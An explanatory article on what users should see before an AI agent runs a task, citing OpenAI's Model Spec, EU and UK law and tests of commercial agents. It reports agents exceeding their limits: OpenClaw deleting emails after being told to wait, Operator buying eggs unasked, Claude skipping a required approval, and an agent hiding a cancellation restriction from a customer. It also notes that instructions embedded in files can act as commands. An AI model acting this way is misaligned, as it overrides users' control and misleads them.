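# What users should be shown before an AI agent starts a task: scope, readable files, side effects, cost and the limits of cancelling

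## What is a pre-execution disclosure?

A pre-execution disclosure is the information a user sees about a whole task before an AI agent starts it. The agent may edit files, send messages and spend money on the user's behalf, and some of these actions can't be undone. Before the agent starts, the user can still narrow the task or call it off at no cost. A disclosure can cover five things: which version of the files or data the agent will work on, what else it may read, what it may change or send, roughly how long it will take and what it will cost, and what cancelling will not undo.

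### One small task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small business types, "Tidy the invoices folder and email the totals to the accountant." A language model on its own could only write advice about this. To do the work, it needs tools, such as a file editor, a terminal (a window for typed commands) or an email account. A *task agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A *tool call* is one request by the model to use a tool, such as to read a file or send an email. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, enforces limits and shows prompts to the user.

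The harness first sends the model the owner's request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to list the files in Invoices. The harness runs it and returns 43 file names. The model then calls a tool to open the files, and the harness returns their text. Next, the model makes a series of calls to rename the files by date and customer, followed by one call each to write the sums into a new spreadsheet, look up the accountant's address and send the email. The task ends when the model replies with text and no tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that the agent's output includes any changes it made on the machine as well as its closing message.

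Writers use "model", "agent" and "harness" in different ways. Bolin treats "agent" and "harness" as near synonyms. Anthropic calls its product Claude Code the harness around its Claude models. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* distinguishes all three terms. The distinction matters here because a harness can block a tool call regardless of what the model writes.

### Before, during and after the task

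A *permission prompt* asks the user, usually during a task, to allow one tool call or one kind of tool call. In a typical example, the system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) pauses the agent and asks whether it may email the contents of one named file to one named address. The question is clear, but by the time the owner sees such a prompt about the accountant, the agent has already read some files and renamed 43.

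The question also covers only one call at a time. Say the agent opens a bank statement, copies the balance into the spreadsheet and emails the spreadsheet. The owner might allow each of those calls but would never have agreed to all of them together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is named after this problem. The harness can't ask about everything either, because people who see hundreds of similar prompts stop reading them.

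A log is a record of what the agent did that the user can read afterwards. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A log can be exact because everything in it has already happened. That also means the user can't use it to prevent any of those actions, only to find out what to repair.

A good disclosure does not make prompts during the task unnecessary. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. One task was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students objected to this and 18 wanted a preview, even though sending an email was the task. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still expected it to stop and check. These students would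 have learned nothing new from a disclosure that the agent would send one email to the professor. They wanted to see the message itself, which did not exist until the agent had written it, so only a prompt at that point could have shown it to them. The sample was small and came from one university. None of the students saw a disclosure, so the study does not establish how much one would have helped with the other four tasks.

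### The five fields

1. The *data in scope* are the files or records the task is about, in a stated version; naming them keeps the agent from editing the wrong one.
2. The *readable data* are everything the agent is technically able to read during the task, whether or not the task needs it; listing them lets the user move or close off a private file first.
3. A *side effect* is any change, message, expense or disclosure of data that the task causes outside the agent's answer; this field guards against the email nobody expected.
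4. Time and cost are what the task will probably take and the most it can take; the mistake here is an unexpected bill.
5. The limits of cancelling are the effects that remain after the user presses Stop; without this field, users may believe that Stop reverses what the agent has done.

These mistakes are all plausible. The agent may work on a different version of the project than the user expects. According to Anthropic, Claude Code starts from a fresh clone of the project when it runs in the cloud. This is a new copy from the shared store, so it lacks edits that exist only on the user's laptop. On the laptop, users are more likely to be surprised by what the agent can read. Claude Code can access the folder in which the user starts it, but it can also use any command the user could type, which gives it access to much more. Several students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues were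 uneasy that an agent looking for a tuition deadline had read unrelated financial documents. Eight were surprised that a request for a schedule had left a new file in their folder.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents, which show what can go wrong but not how often. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Running the agent costs money too. Anthropic's toolkit for developers doesn't limit the number of steps or the spending unless the developer sets a limit. The actual cost arrives with the final result, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

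The best-known case of a user struggling to stop an agent happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. It began clearing the inbox. Messages from Yue's phone did not stop it, so Yue had to run to the computer and kill the processes. Wang and colleagues report that the agent had by then irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The agent's apology, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, describes hundreds of emails as trashed and archived, and mail in that state is usually recoverable. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the emails could be recovered, which a user trying to stop an agent would want to know.

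### Facts, limits and forecasts

On a screen the five fields would look alike. They deserve different kinds of trust.

A pre-execution disclosure includes some facts that the harness can look up before the task starts, such as how many files the folder holds, when someone last saved them, and which other folders the agent's account can open. These facts can become outdated. If the owner saves a corrected invoice three minutes after the harness has looked, the harness has to check again before it reads or changes the file.

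A disclosure can also state limits that the harness can enforce, such as no changes outside one folder, no recipient but the accountant, or no spending above two dollars. Limits are the most valuable thing a disclosure can contain because they hold whatever the model does, provided the harness actually enforces them and blocks every way around them. Bolin mentions that the sandbox in Codex, a barrier around files and network access, applies only to the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user adds have to enforce their own restrictions. If a disclosure listed "no network access" because of that sandbox, it could be false as soon as the user connected an outside service.

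The clearest example of an apparent limit is Yue's instruction to wait, which was only a sentence in the conversation. When the conversation grew too long, the software condensed it into a summary, a step called compaction, and by Yue's account the summary left out the instruction. Anthropic warns that instructions can be lost this way in Claude Code. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents and found that 12 enforced them deterministically, either through ordinary code or by asking the user. Where an AI model judges whether an action breaks the rules, "should not" is more accurate than "cannot" in a disclosure.

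The remaining items are forecasts of how long the task will take, what it will cost, and which of the readable files the agent will open. A forecast can be wrong even when nothing has malfunctioned. A single field can contain more than one kind of information. For cost, the price per unit of model use is a fact, the *estimate* of the total is a forecast, and the *cap*, at which the harness stops the task, is a limit. A cap limits the bill but doesn't guarantee that the work will be finished. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that repairs failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports. A cap of two turns would have stopped the agent just before the edit, so the user would have paid for a run that repaired nothing.

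The field on cancelling also combines what can be known before the task starts with what cannot. The harness can store information about whether each tool's effects can be undone. Renaming a file is *reversible*, since the old name can be restored exactly; a purchase may be only *compensable*, meaning that a refund offsets it; an email that has reached its reader is *irreversible*. Claude Code, for instance, saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but it has no such copies for remote systems such as databases. Nobody knows beforehand which of these steps the agent will have completed when the user presses Stop, so the field has to take the form "if this has happened, cancelling will not undo it".

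It is safer for the facts and limits in a disclosure to come directly from the harness and for the model to supply the forecast, because a model can write a fluent summary of what it is about to do and omit the most important part. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes an agent handling a shop customer's returns and cancellations. The system could cancel only the whole order, not single items. The agent had recorded the relevant context in its private reasoning, but it asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling without mentioning the restriction. This is one transcript, though the paper presents it as a representative failure.

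### Why an agent is harder to describe than a program

Ordinary software has shown people what it is about to do for decades. A payroll program can list 31 payments and their total before it runs, because a programmer fixed the steps in advance and the data are already there. An agent chooses each step as it works, based on the result of the last one. If one of the 43 invoices gives no amount, the agent may look for the payment in a bank statement two folders away. That step isn't on any list when the owner presses Start, because the agent hasn't yet found that the amount is missing. The owner hasn't specified the steps either, since Anthropic advises users to describe the goal and let Claude choose the files and commands.

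Michael and Roesner name three properties that make permissions harder for agents than for earlier software. Agents are nondeterministic, so the same request can lead to different actions on a second run. The range of things they can do is open-ended. They also unavoidably mix instructions with data. The model receives the text of an invoice in the same stream as the owner's request, so a line of small print asking for copies to be sent to another address may work as a command. Even an accurate account of the agent's plan at the start can therefore become wrong after the agent opens a file partway through the task.

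One remedy is to let the agent investigate before it proposes a plan. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent reads, searches and runs exploratory commands before it edits any source file, according to Anthropic. The plan will be better informed, but the agent has already read the data by the time the user sees the plan, so the disclosure has to list readable data before planning starts. Later results can still force the plan to change. A disclosure therefore works better if it sets firm limits on what may happen and marks the steps the agent will probably take as a guess. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar idea in its agreed "scope of autonomy".

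Below is a possible disclosure for the invoice task. Once the owner has set the limits, the harness can fill in every line except the estimate without a prediction from the model.

> Task: Tidy the Invoices folder and email the totals to the accountant.<br>
> Works on: The 43 files in Documents/Invoices, as saved at 09:12 today.<br>
> Can also read: Your contacts and everything else in Documents, including Bank and Medical. It cannot read your mailbox.<br>
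> May change: File names and subfolders inside Invoices, plus one new spreadsheet of totals. It cannot delete files or edit the contents of the invoices.<br>
> May send: One email, to the accountant only. You will see the text and attachment before it is sent. The agent cannot buy anything.<br>
> Estimate: 5 to 15 minutes and $0.40 to $1.20. The real figures may be higher.<br>
> Cap: The task stops at 30 minutes or $2.00, even if it is unfinished.<br>
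> If you press Stop: No new step begins. Renamed files keep their new names until you choose Undo. A sent email cannot be recalled.

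## Who says that users must be told?

None of the laws covered here requires the maker of an AI agent to show users all five fields before a task. OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to such a rule, but it is a target the company set for how its own models should behave. EU law has binding requirements that relate to some of the fields, but lawmakers wrote them with product manuals, web shops and privacy notices in mind. Singapore and the UK have published guidance on agents that is more specific than EU law but has less legal force.

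### The agreed scope

OpenAI added two principles for agents to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In the 27 October 2025 version, both have root-level authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can switch them off.

The first principle is "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". An agent that books a trip can't ask about every step, so OpenAI wants the user and the agent to agree on how far the agent may go. The scope must cover which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's "side effects" include the time and money a task takes and the data or access it needs. The agent must stay within the scope even when a step outside it seems to help the user. If it can't finish the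 task within the scope, it must tell the user and ask for a wider one.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. If the agent hands part of the work to other agents, those agents have the same limits and must obey the same requests to stop.

OpenAI's main example is a business trip to London. A user asks for flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf from 15 to 18 March and ground transport, and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything through a saved travel account. In the reply OpenAI approves of, the assistant checks with the user once before booking anything. It lists the flights (assuming the user prefers non-stop ones), three hotel nights and the transfers. It also proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections.

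The user had never mentioned a budget, so this question is worth the interruption. But the $4,000 is only a cap, so the user still doesn't know whether the trip will probably cost $2,500 or $3,900. The assistant also doesn't say whether the flights and hotel are refundable, which the user would want to know if the meetings might be cancelled.

A scope doesn't have to appear on the screen. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has turned on a setting that applies code changes automatically and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak. The assistant edits the code without checking first, and OpenAI marks this as correct because the product's design already sets the scope. The release notes also allow for "explicit or implicit agreement". OpenAI therefore requires a shared understanding, and telling the user before the task starts is only one way to reach it. Someone who turned on the setting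 months ago has agreed to a scope in OpenAI's sense, even if they no longer remember what it covers.

### The ScopeOfAutonomy record

OpenAI wants scopes recorded in a partly structured form so that the platform can check, enforce and audit them. Its example record, `ScopeOfAutonomy`, has five fields: `allowed_tools`, `latest_time`, `max_cost`, `tool_constraints` and `additional_details`, which holds free text. The table shows the invoice task from the previous section in this format.

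| Field of the disclosure | Slot in the record | Entry for the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Data in scope | No named slot | Free text: the 43 files in Invoices, as saved at 09:12 |
| Readable data | No named slot, though `tool_constraints` can narrow it | File tools open Documents only; no access to the mailbox |
| Side effects | `allowed_tools` and `tool_constraints` | Rename files in Invoices, create one spreadsheet, send one email to the accountant |
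| Time and cost | `latest_time` and `max_cost`, for caps only | Stop after 30 minutes or at $2.00 |
| Limits of cancelling | No named slot | Free text: a sent email cannot be recalled |

The record is strongest in the fields that a harness can enforce. Ordinary code can compare a running total with `max_cost` or refuse a tool that isn't on the list. It can't do much with a sentence in `additional_details`, which is where the version of the files, the limits of cancelling and any estimate of time or cost would have to go.

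The single slot for cost is also ambiguous. In the London example, the $4,000 is for flights, hotel and transfers, but OpenAI notes that generating text can also use up a user's time and money. A harness would need a definition of `max_cost` that specifies whether it limits the purchases, the running costs or the sum of the two. The difference is small for a trip, but an agent looking for cheap eggs could spend $6 on computing, more than the user would save.

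OpenAI designed the record for the platform and doesn't require products to show it to the user, so a product could keep a complete record without displaying any of it.

### Side effects and the email clean-up

Under the second principle, "Control and communicate side effects", the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and avoid bad surprises. OpenAI defines side effects as lasting bad outcomes that the user may not have meant to allow. Its list includes purchases, emails and deleted files, and others that users are less likely to think of, such as gaining wider permissions or making a web request that contains private data. In one example, a link recommended on a web page for checking eligibility for a tax credit contains the user's income and social security number, so the agent would give both away just by opening it.

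Before an irreversible step, the model should consider backing up the current state, doing a dry run, and recording its actions and how to reverse them. It should also prefer steps it can reverse itself over those the user would have to reverse. These measures would provide much of what a user needs to know about cancelling. The release notes summarize the principle as a duty to "minimize and disclose irreversible actions", the closest OpenAI comes to requiring the fifth field.

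The example for this principle resembles what went wrong in Summer Yue's inbox. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete "old promotional emails from the last 6 months". In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant warns that both actions could be hard to undo. It offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. In the reply that OpenAI rejects, the assistant cheerfully agrees and starts at once.

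Archiving is the best idea in the approved reply because, unlike a warning alone, it makes the action reversible. But the assistant never establishes which emails the user means. "Old" emails "from the last 6 months" could mean all promotional emails received in that period or only the older ones. A line stating the data in scope, such as "1,140 promotional emails received since 5 June", would have revealed the misunderstanding.

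### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, it keeps the London example, with the same budget and deadline, and the ban on leaving the agreed scope.

OpenAI has moved the second principle, "Control and communicate side effects", from root level to user level, according to the list of changes quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Users can now override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but includes a comment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right for users, who could always agree to a wider scope, but the change also affects what developers can do. Under the 2025 rules, a developer's explicit instruction can override a user-level principle too,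 and Mowshowitz found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. A company that builds a shopping agent could therefore tell the model to stop mentioning side effects, and its customers might never know.

The new version also has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In one new example, an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the agent must stop and check, because fraudsters often begin by requesting such a change. The payment would still be within the scope as the user worded it, but the user had presumably agreed to pay the supplier, and the new account may belong to someone else. A disclosure at the start could have included the rule that a change of bank details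 triggers a question, even though it could not have included the new account number.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model now also must not claim that something has been saved, deleted or forgotten when it doesn't know this, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). This affects how far users can trust a disclosure that the model writes. For unclear, sensitive or expensive actions, the model should state its assumption or ask.

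All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. Other AI models graded the answers, so the grading also has errors. The study appeared in the same month as OpenAI's two principles for agents, so it doesn't measure how well current models follow them.

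### Anthropic's constitution and an earlier proposal

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is also a company's statement of how its models should behave. It contains nothing like the ScopeOfAutonomy record, and Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement about when to interrupt. Anthropic notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, for instance by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Claude should be especially careful with potentially destructive actions. Anthropic thinks a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

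That moment usually comes in the middle of a task, so the user would see a permission prompt. But Anthropic says Claude should preferably raise any concerns about a task before starting it rather than abandon the work halfway, because an unfinished action can do more harm than finishing or never starting. An agent that stopped after renaming 20 of the 43 invoices would leave the owner with two naming systems in one folder.

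Both pieces of advice are relevant to side effects and the limits of cancelling. Neither guarantees that the user will be told anything, because Claude raises a concern only if it has one. An agent that confidently misunderstands the request will have no concerns to raise, even though its user needs a disclosure more than most users do.

Both companies' rules draw on older ideas. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues, which OpenAI published in December 2023, proposed seven practices for operating agents safely as a starting point for discussion. They included requiring a person's approval for some actions, making an agent's activity legible to its user and ensuring that someone can always switch it off. The Model Spec turned several of these practices into instructions to a model.

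### The EU's AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are legally binding, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components in regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that tidies invoices would not.

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and required computing resources. The instructions go to the "deployer", a person or organisation that uses the system professionally, which excludes private individuals using it for personal purposes. They can describe the kinds of side effects a product may have, and perhaps its typical running time. But the provider writes them once for the whole product, so they can't list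 the files that a particular task will change.

Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The stop requirement comes close to the field on cancelling, and in one way goes further, because a safe halt protects people better than a warning about an unsafe one. But the provider doesn't have to list what will remain after the halt, such as rejection letters the agent has already sent to applicants.

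Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk, and its basic duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. Someone who has just given an agent a task already knows this, so the rule is more useful to people whom the agent contacts, such as a restaurant employee who answers a call from a booking agent. Other parts of the article require labels on certain AI-generated content. Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose any of the five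 fields.

### Consumer law and the payment button

EU consumer law is stricter about money. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 binds businesses that sell to consumers, through national laws. Before an online order, the seller must state the product's main characteristics and total price. Article 8(2) requires the seller to repeat the key facts directly before the order and to label the button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the seller fails to do this, the consumer isn't bound by the contract, which is a more direct remedy than any other rule in this section gives the user.

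An agent can be involved in two contracts. One is between the user and the company that provides the agent. If that company can't reasonably calculate the total price in advance, it may instead state how it will calculate it. For an agent that charges by use, a price per unit can be enough, and the directive requires neither an estimate nor a cap for each task. In *Conny* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the company must still provide the button when the obligation to pay depends on a later condition. Whether each new task counts as a separate order depends on the contract, but a user who has already signed up for metered billing has probably placed the only order that the directive covers.

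The other contract is with a shop or hotel from which the agent buys something. The seller has to display the price and the button, but the agent reads the page and clicks. The directive has no special rule for orders placed by software. It protects the consumer against the seller, who may have done everything correctly. If OpenAI's Operator agent had bought its $31 eggs from a European shop with a properly labelled button, the buyer's complaint would have been about the agent.

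The directive also covers part of what cancelling can't undo. Consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, and since 19 June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for doing so. Exceptions include goods that spoil quickly and hotel rooms booked for specific dates, and the seller has to tell the consumer in advance when the right doesn't apply. Most of the directive, including the right to withdraw, doesn't apply to passenger transport, although the payment button is still compulsory there. An EU consumer booking the trip to London would have no right under the directive to withdraw from the flights or the hotel. The sellers' pages may contain this information, but the user won't see it unless the agent passes it on.

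### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whom data are about, who are often not the people using the agent. Under Article 13, an organisation that collects personal data from someone must tell that person, when it collects the data, why it wants them, who will receive them and how long it will keep them, among other things. The duty falls on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

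In the invoice task, the business owner is normally the controller of the customers' data and so has to inform the customers. The company that runs the agent is usually a "processor", which handles the data on the owner's behalf. Because a processor can count as a recipient, the owner may have to check whether the privacy notice covers an outside AI service before giving an agent access to the folder. The AI company is itself a controller of the owner's account data and has to inform the owner. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a private person who sorts family emails has no such duties, but the exemption doesn't cover the company providing the agent.

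Of the five fields, Article 13 covers only readable data and side effects that disclose data to others, and it covers both only in general terms. The controller may name categories of recipients instead of individual ones, and doesn't have to list the data, presumably because the person has just supplied them. (Article 14 of the GDPR, on data obtained from elsewhere, does require the categories of data.) A customer might also read the privacy notice in March, months before the agent opens the invoice in December. A company can comply fully with Article 13 without telling the owner that the agent can open the folder called Medical.

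### Official guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that build or deploy agents. The authority advises them to limit in advance what an agent can do and which tools and data it can access, and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also advises them to tell users what the agent may do and how it handles their data. This advice covers readable data and side effects more directly than any of the EU laws above. But an organisation can follow it by giving a general description of the product, without stating the exact version of the files or estimating what each task will cost.

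In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. It mainly covers agents that deal with customers, for example by answering questions or handling refunds. The CMA says a business is responsible for what its agent does, much as it is for what its staff do, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance adds no duties to existing consumer law, which is binding. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it.

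That Act also prohibits businesses from omitting material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision about a transaction. This could in principle cover any of the five fields. A company that sold an agent to consumers without mentioning that it could make purchases with their saved cards would have trouble defending the omission. The rule is much harder to apply to a single task. Pressing Start looks like a decision about a transaction if each run costs money, but the rule probably does not apply if the user has already paid for the month and the agent is only going to rename files.

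## What do agent products show before a run?

Some products give users part of this information before an agent starts, even though no law requires it. For example, the launch dialog for Claude Code's cloud code reviews shows what the agents will review and roughly what the review will cost, but not what else the agents can read or what the user loses by stopping them. Many other agents ask for permission during the task instead. Two researchers tested five commercial agents in 2026 and found that some of the permission settings didn't do what their labels suggested.

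### The launch dialog of a cloud review

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, a folder whose history they record with the version-control system Git. Each entry in that history is a commit, an identifiable version (or *revision*) of the files. A branch is a separate line of commits for working on a change, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another.

The command `/code-review ultra` starts a group of AI agents on Anthropic's servers. They look for bugs in a branch or pull request and report only those they could reproduce. The feature is a research preview, so Anthropic may change what it does and what it costs.

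Suppose a programmer changes 12 files in a web shop's checkout code and runs Claude Code's review command. Claude Code shows a dialog with the scope of the review, the number of free runs left and the estimated cost. For a branch, the dialog also gives the number of files and lines. If the programmer adds a remark such as "check the discount codes", the dialog shows it as a note, but the review still covers the whole branch. The agents start only after the programmer confirms.

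Unless the user chooses another starting point, the review covers the differences between the current branch and the project's default branch, including uncommitted changes. A programmer who expects 12 files but sees a count of 212 is probably comparing against the wrong branch. Claude Code currently refuses to review branch changes above 500 files or 8,000 lines, and it names the files with the most changed lines.

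On a project's first commit, or on a branch that shares no history with the default branch, the agents have nothing to compare with, so they review every file that Git tracks, within the same size limits. In an ordinary session, the user has to confirm this in the dialog first.

### What leaves the computer

The file count covers only the changes under review, but the agents can read much more. For a branch, Claude Code uploads the repository as a bundle, under the same rules as its other cloud sessions. According to Anthropic, if the user has a full copy of the project, the bundle includes the history of every branch and any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. The programmer may therefore see 12 files in the dialog but upload several years of work, including a password that a colleague committed by mistake and deleted the next day.

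The bundle must be smaller than 100 MB. If it isn't, Claude Code tries to send only the current branch, and then a single snapshot without history. It may therefore send less history for a very large project than for a small one.

Claude Code has some protection for passwords and keys when it uploads code for a cloud review, but this depends on the operating system. On macOS and Linux, it doesn't upload uncommitted changes to files with typical names for secrets, such as `.env`, and it shows a notice listing them. If an older version of such a file is already in a commit, it still uploads that version. On Windows (outside the built-in Linux environment), Claude Code uploads uncommitted changes whatever the file's name.

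For a pull request, the cloud environment copies the project from the code-hosting site GitHub, using the account the user has connected to Claude. Claude Code uploads nothing from the user's computer.

### Posting the findings

When the review is of a GitHub pull request, the dialog also offers the option "Run and post the findings to the PR as me". If the user chooses it, Claude posts the findings as a comment from the user's account, with a note that Claude Code generated it. This discloses the side effect well because the option states both the action and whose name will be on it. The user also has to choose it for each run. If they typed `--post` with the command, Claude Code preselects the option but still waits for them to confirm.

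The user can't see the comment yet because the agents haven't written it. A preview might matter even more here than for the email to the professor in the study by Pochampally and colleagues. If the agents found a security hole in a public project, the comment would reveal it to everyone before anyone had fixed it. A cautious user can start the review without posting, read the findings and then post them by hand.

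### Price, time and stopping

Subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans get three free runs per account, and these don't renew. After that, a review typically costs $5 to $25, depending on the size of the change. Anthropic gives no maximum price for a single review, although the limits on files and lines probably keep the cost from rising very far.

A review typically takes 5 to 15 minutes, though an older copy of Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* gives 5 to 10 minutes. Anthropic doesn't list the time among the things the dialog shows.

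The user can stop a review while it is running, but Claude Code then returns no partial findings. A free run counts as used once the cloud session starts, so a user who stops the review after 30 seconds, or whose review fails, loses a third of their free runs. A paid review costs only as much as the part that ran, so stopping late saves little. If the cost of a $20 review builds up evenly, a user who stops it at 90% pays $18 and gets no findings.

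The table compares the dialog, as Anthropic documents it, with the five fields.

| Field | In the dialog | Only in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Data in scope | Review scope; for a branch, the number of files and lines | The review includes uncommitted changes to tracked files |
| Readable data | Nothing documented | The upload can include the history of all branches; the rules for secrets differ by operating system |
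| Side effects | The option to post a comment | Claude posts nothing if the user closes the session before the review ends |
| Time and cost | Free runs left and estimated cost | The typical time; the point at which a free run counts as used |
| Limits of cancelling | Nothing documented | No partial findings; a free run stays used; the user pays for the part that ran |

Anthropic describes the dialog in words, so the actual screen may contain more. If it doesn't, three extra lines would fill most of the gaps:

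> Uploads: The whole repository, including the history of all branches (38 MB). Your changes to .env stay on this computer.<br>
> Time: Usually 5 to 15 minutes.<br>
> If you stop: You get no findings. A free run still counts as used. For a paid run, you pay for the part that ran.

The information missing from Claude Code's dialog is easier to provide than the cost estimate it already includes. Of the missing details, only the time has to be forecast. Claude Code has to work out what to upload anyway, and the rules for stopping are the same for every review.

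### Consent by running a command

A script is a file of commands that a computer can run unattended, for example whenever a programmer submits a change. A script can't answer a dialog, so Anthropic provides a separate command, `claude ultrareview`, which starts the same review without one. By running it, the user agrees to the billing, the terms and, if the branch shares no history with the one it is compared with, a review of the whole repository. Adding `--post` counts as consent to the comment.

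This effectively moves the disclosure from the screen to the documentation. That is reasonable for a programmer who has read the documentation and runs the command once, but it works less well when a whole team uses a script that one programmer wrote. If the team submits 20 pull requests a week, the reviews would typically cost $100 to $500, and nobody would have to confirm any of them.

Anthropic sets some limits on this kind of consent. If Claude runs the command during another task, Claude Code will not review a whole repository, because only a person's decision to run it counts as consent. It also will not review a first commit in that case. Before the review runs, the command may ask whether the user trusts the folder, since Git and Claude Code can run programs named in the folder's settings. Pressing Enter counts as no. If nobody is there to answer, the command stops with an error,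 unless the script includes an option that trusts the folder for that run.

Pressing Ctrl-C while the command waits for the findings ends it on the user's computer, but the review may continue in the cloud. The time limit, which Anthropic sets at 45 minutes by default, also ends only the command's wait, so the agents may keep working. In either case, the findings never reach the user's terminal. Running the command again starts a new review, which uses another free run or costs money.

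### What researchers found in five commercial agents

Most of what is known about how agents ask for permission concerns prompts during the task. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems and found two popular ways to reduce users' work in granting permission. In six systems, users write their rules in ordinary language. Five others use the request and its context to predict what the agent should be allowed to do, and users can't set the rules themselves. Predicted rules could be useful in a disclosure if the user saw them before the task and could correct them.

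None of the 21 systems combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and deterministic enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Only one, the system from *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, also protects users' data from the company that provides the agent, which users of a cloud agent otherwise have to trust.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), ChatGPT's chat mode, its agent mode and Codex. They set up each agent in a clean environment and, where possible, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They assigned small tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each permission setting. Finally, they withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

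All of the agents except ChatGPT's agent mode relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users about every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode worked in a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without prompting the user.

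The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". When the researchers selected "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded the call as requiring no approval. They concluded that an AI model sometimes reviewed actions in the user's place. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

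A draft does little harm because nobody receives it and the user can delete it. But these users had asked to decide for themselves, and they saw no notice that Claude had skipped the question. They couldn't switch off the automated review without blocking or disconnecting the tool. Codex handled this better because its automated review had a visible setting and was off by default, although turning it on affected every tool in the session.

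In Cowork, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. The permission prompt misleadingly suggested that starting a new task would end the access. A new session did start without the permission, but an old one still had it when the user reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, users could remove the permission permanently only by changing the operating system's settings or uninstalling the app.

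Michael and Roesner tested only a few versions of five products. The products are closed-source, so the researchers had to infer much of what happened inside them. Their findings are strongest where the agent's behaviour clearly did not match a visible setting, as with the email draft.

### What has changed since

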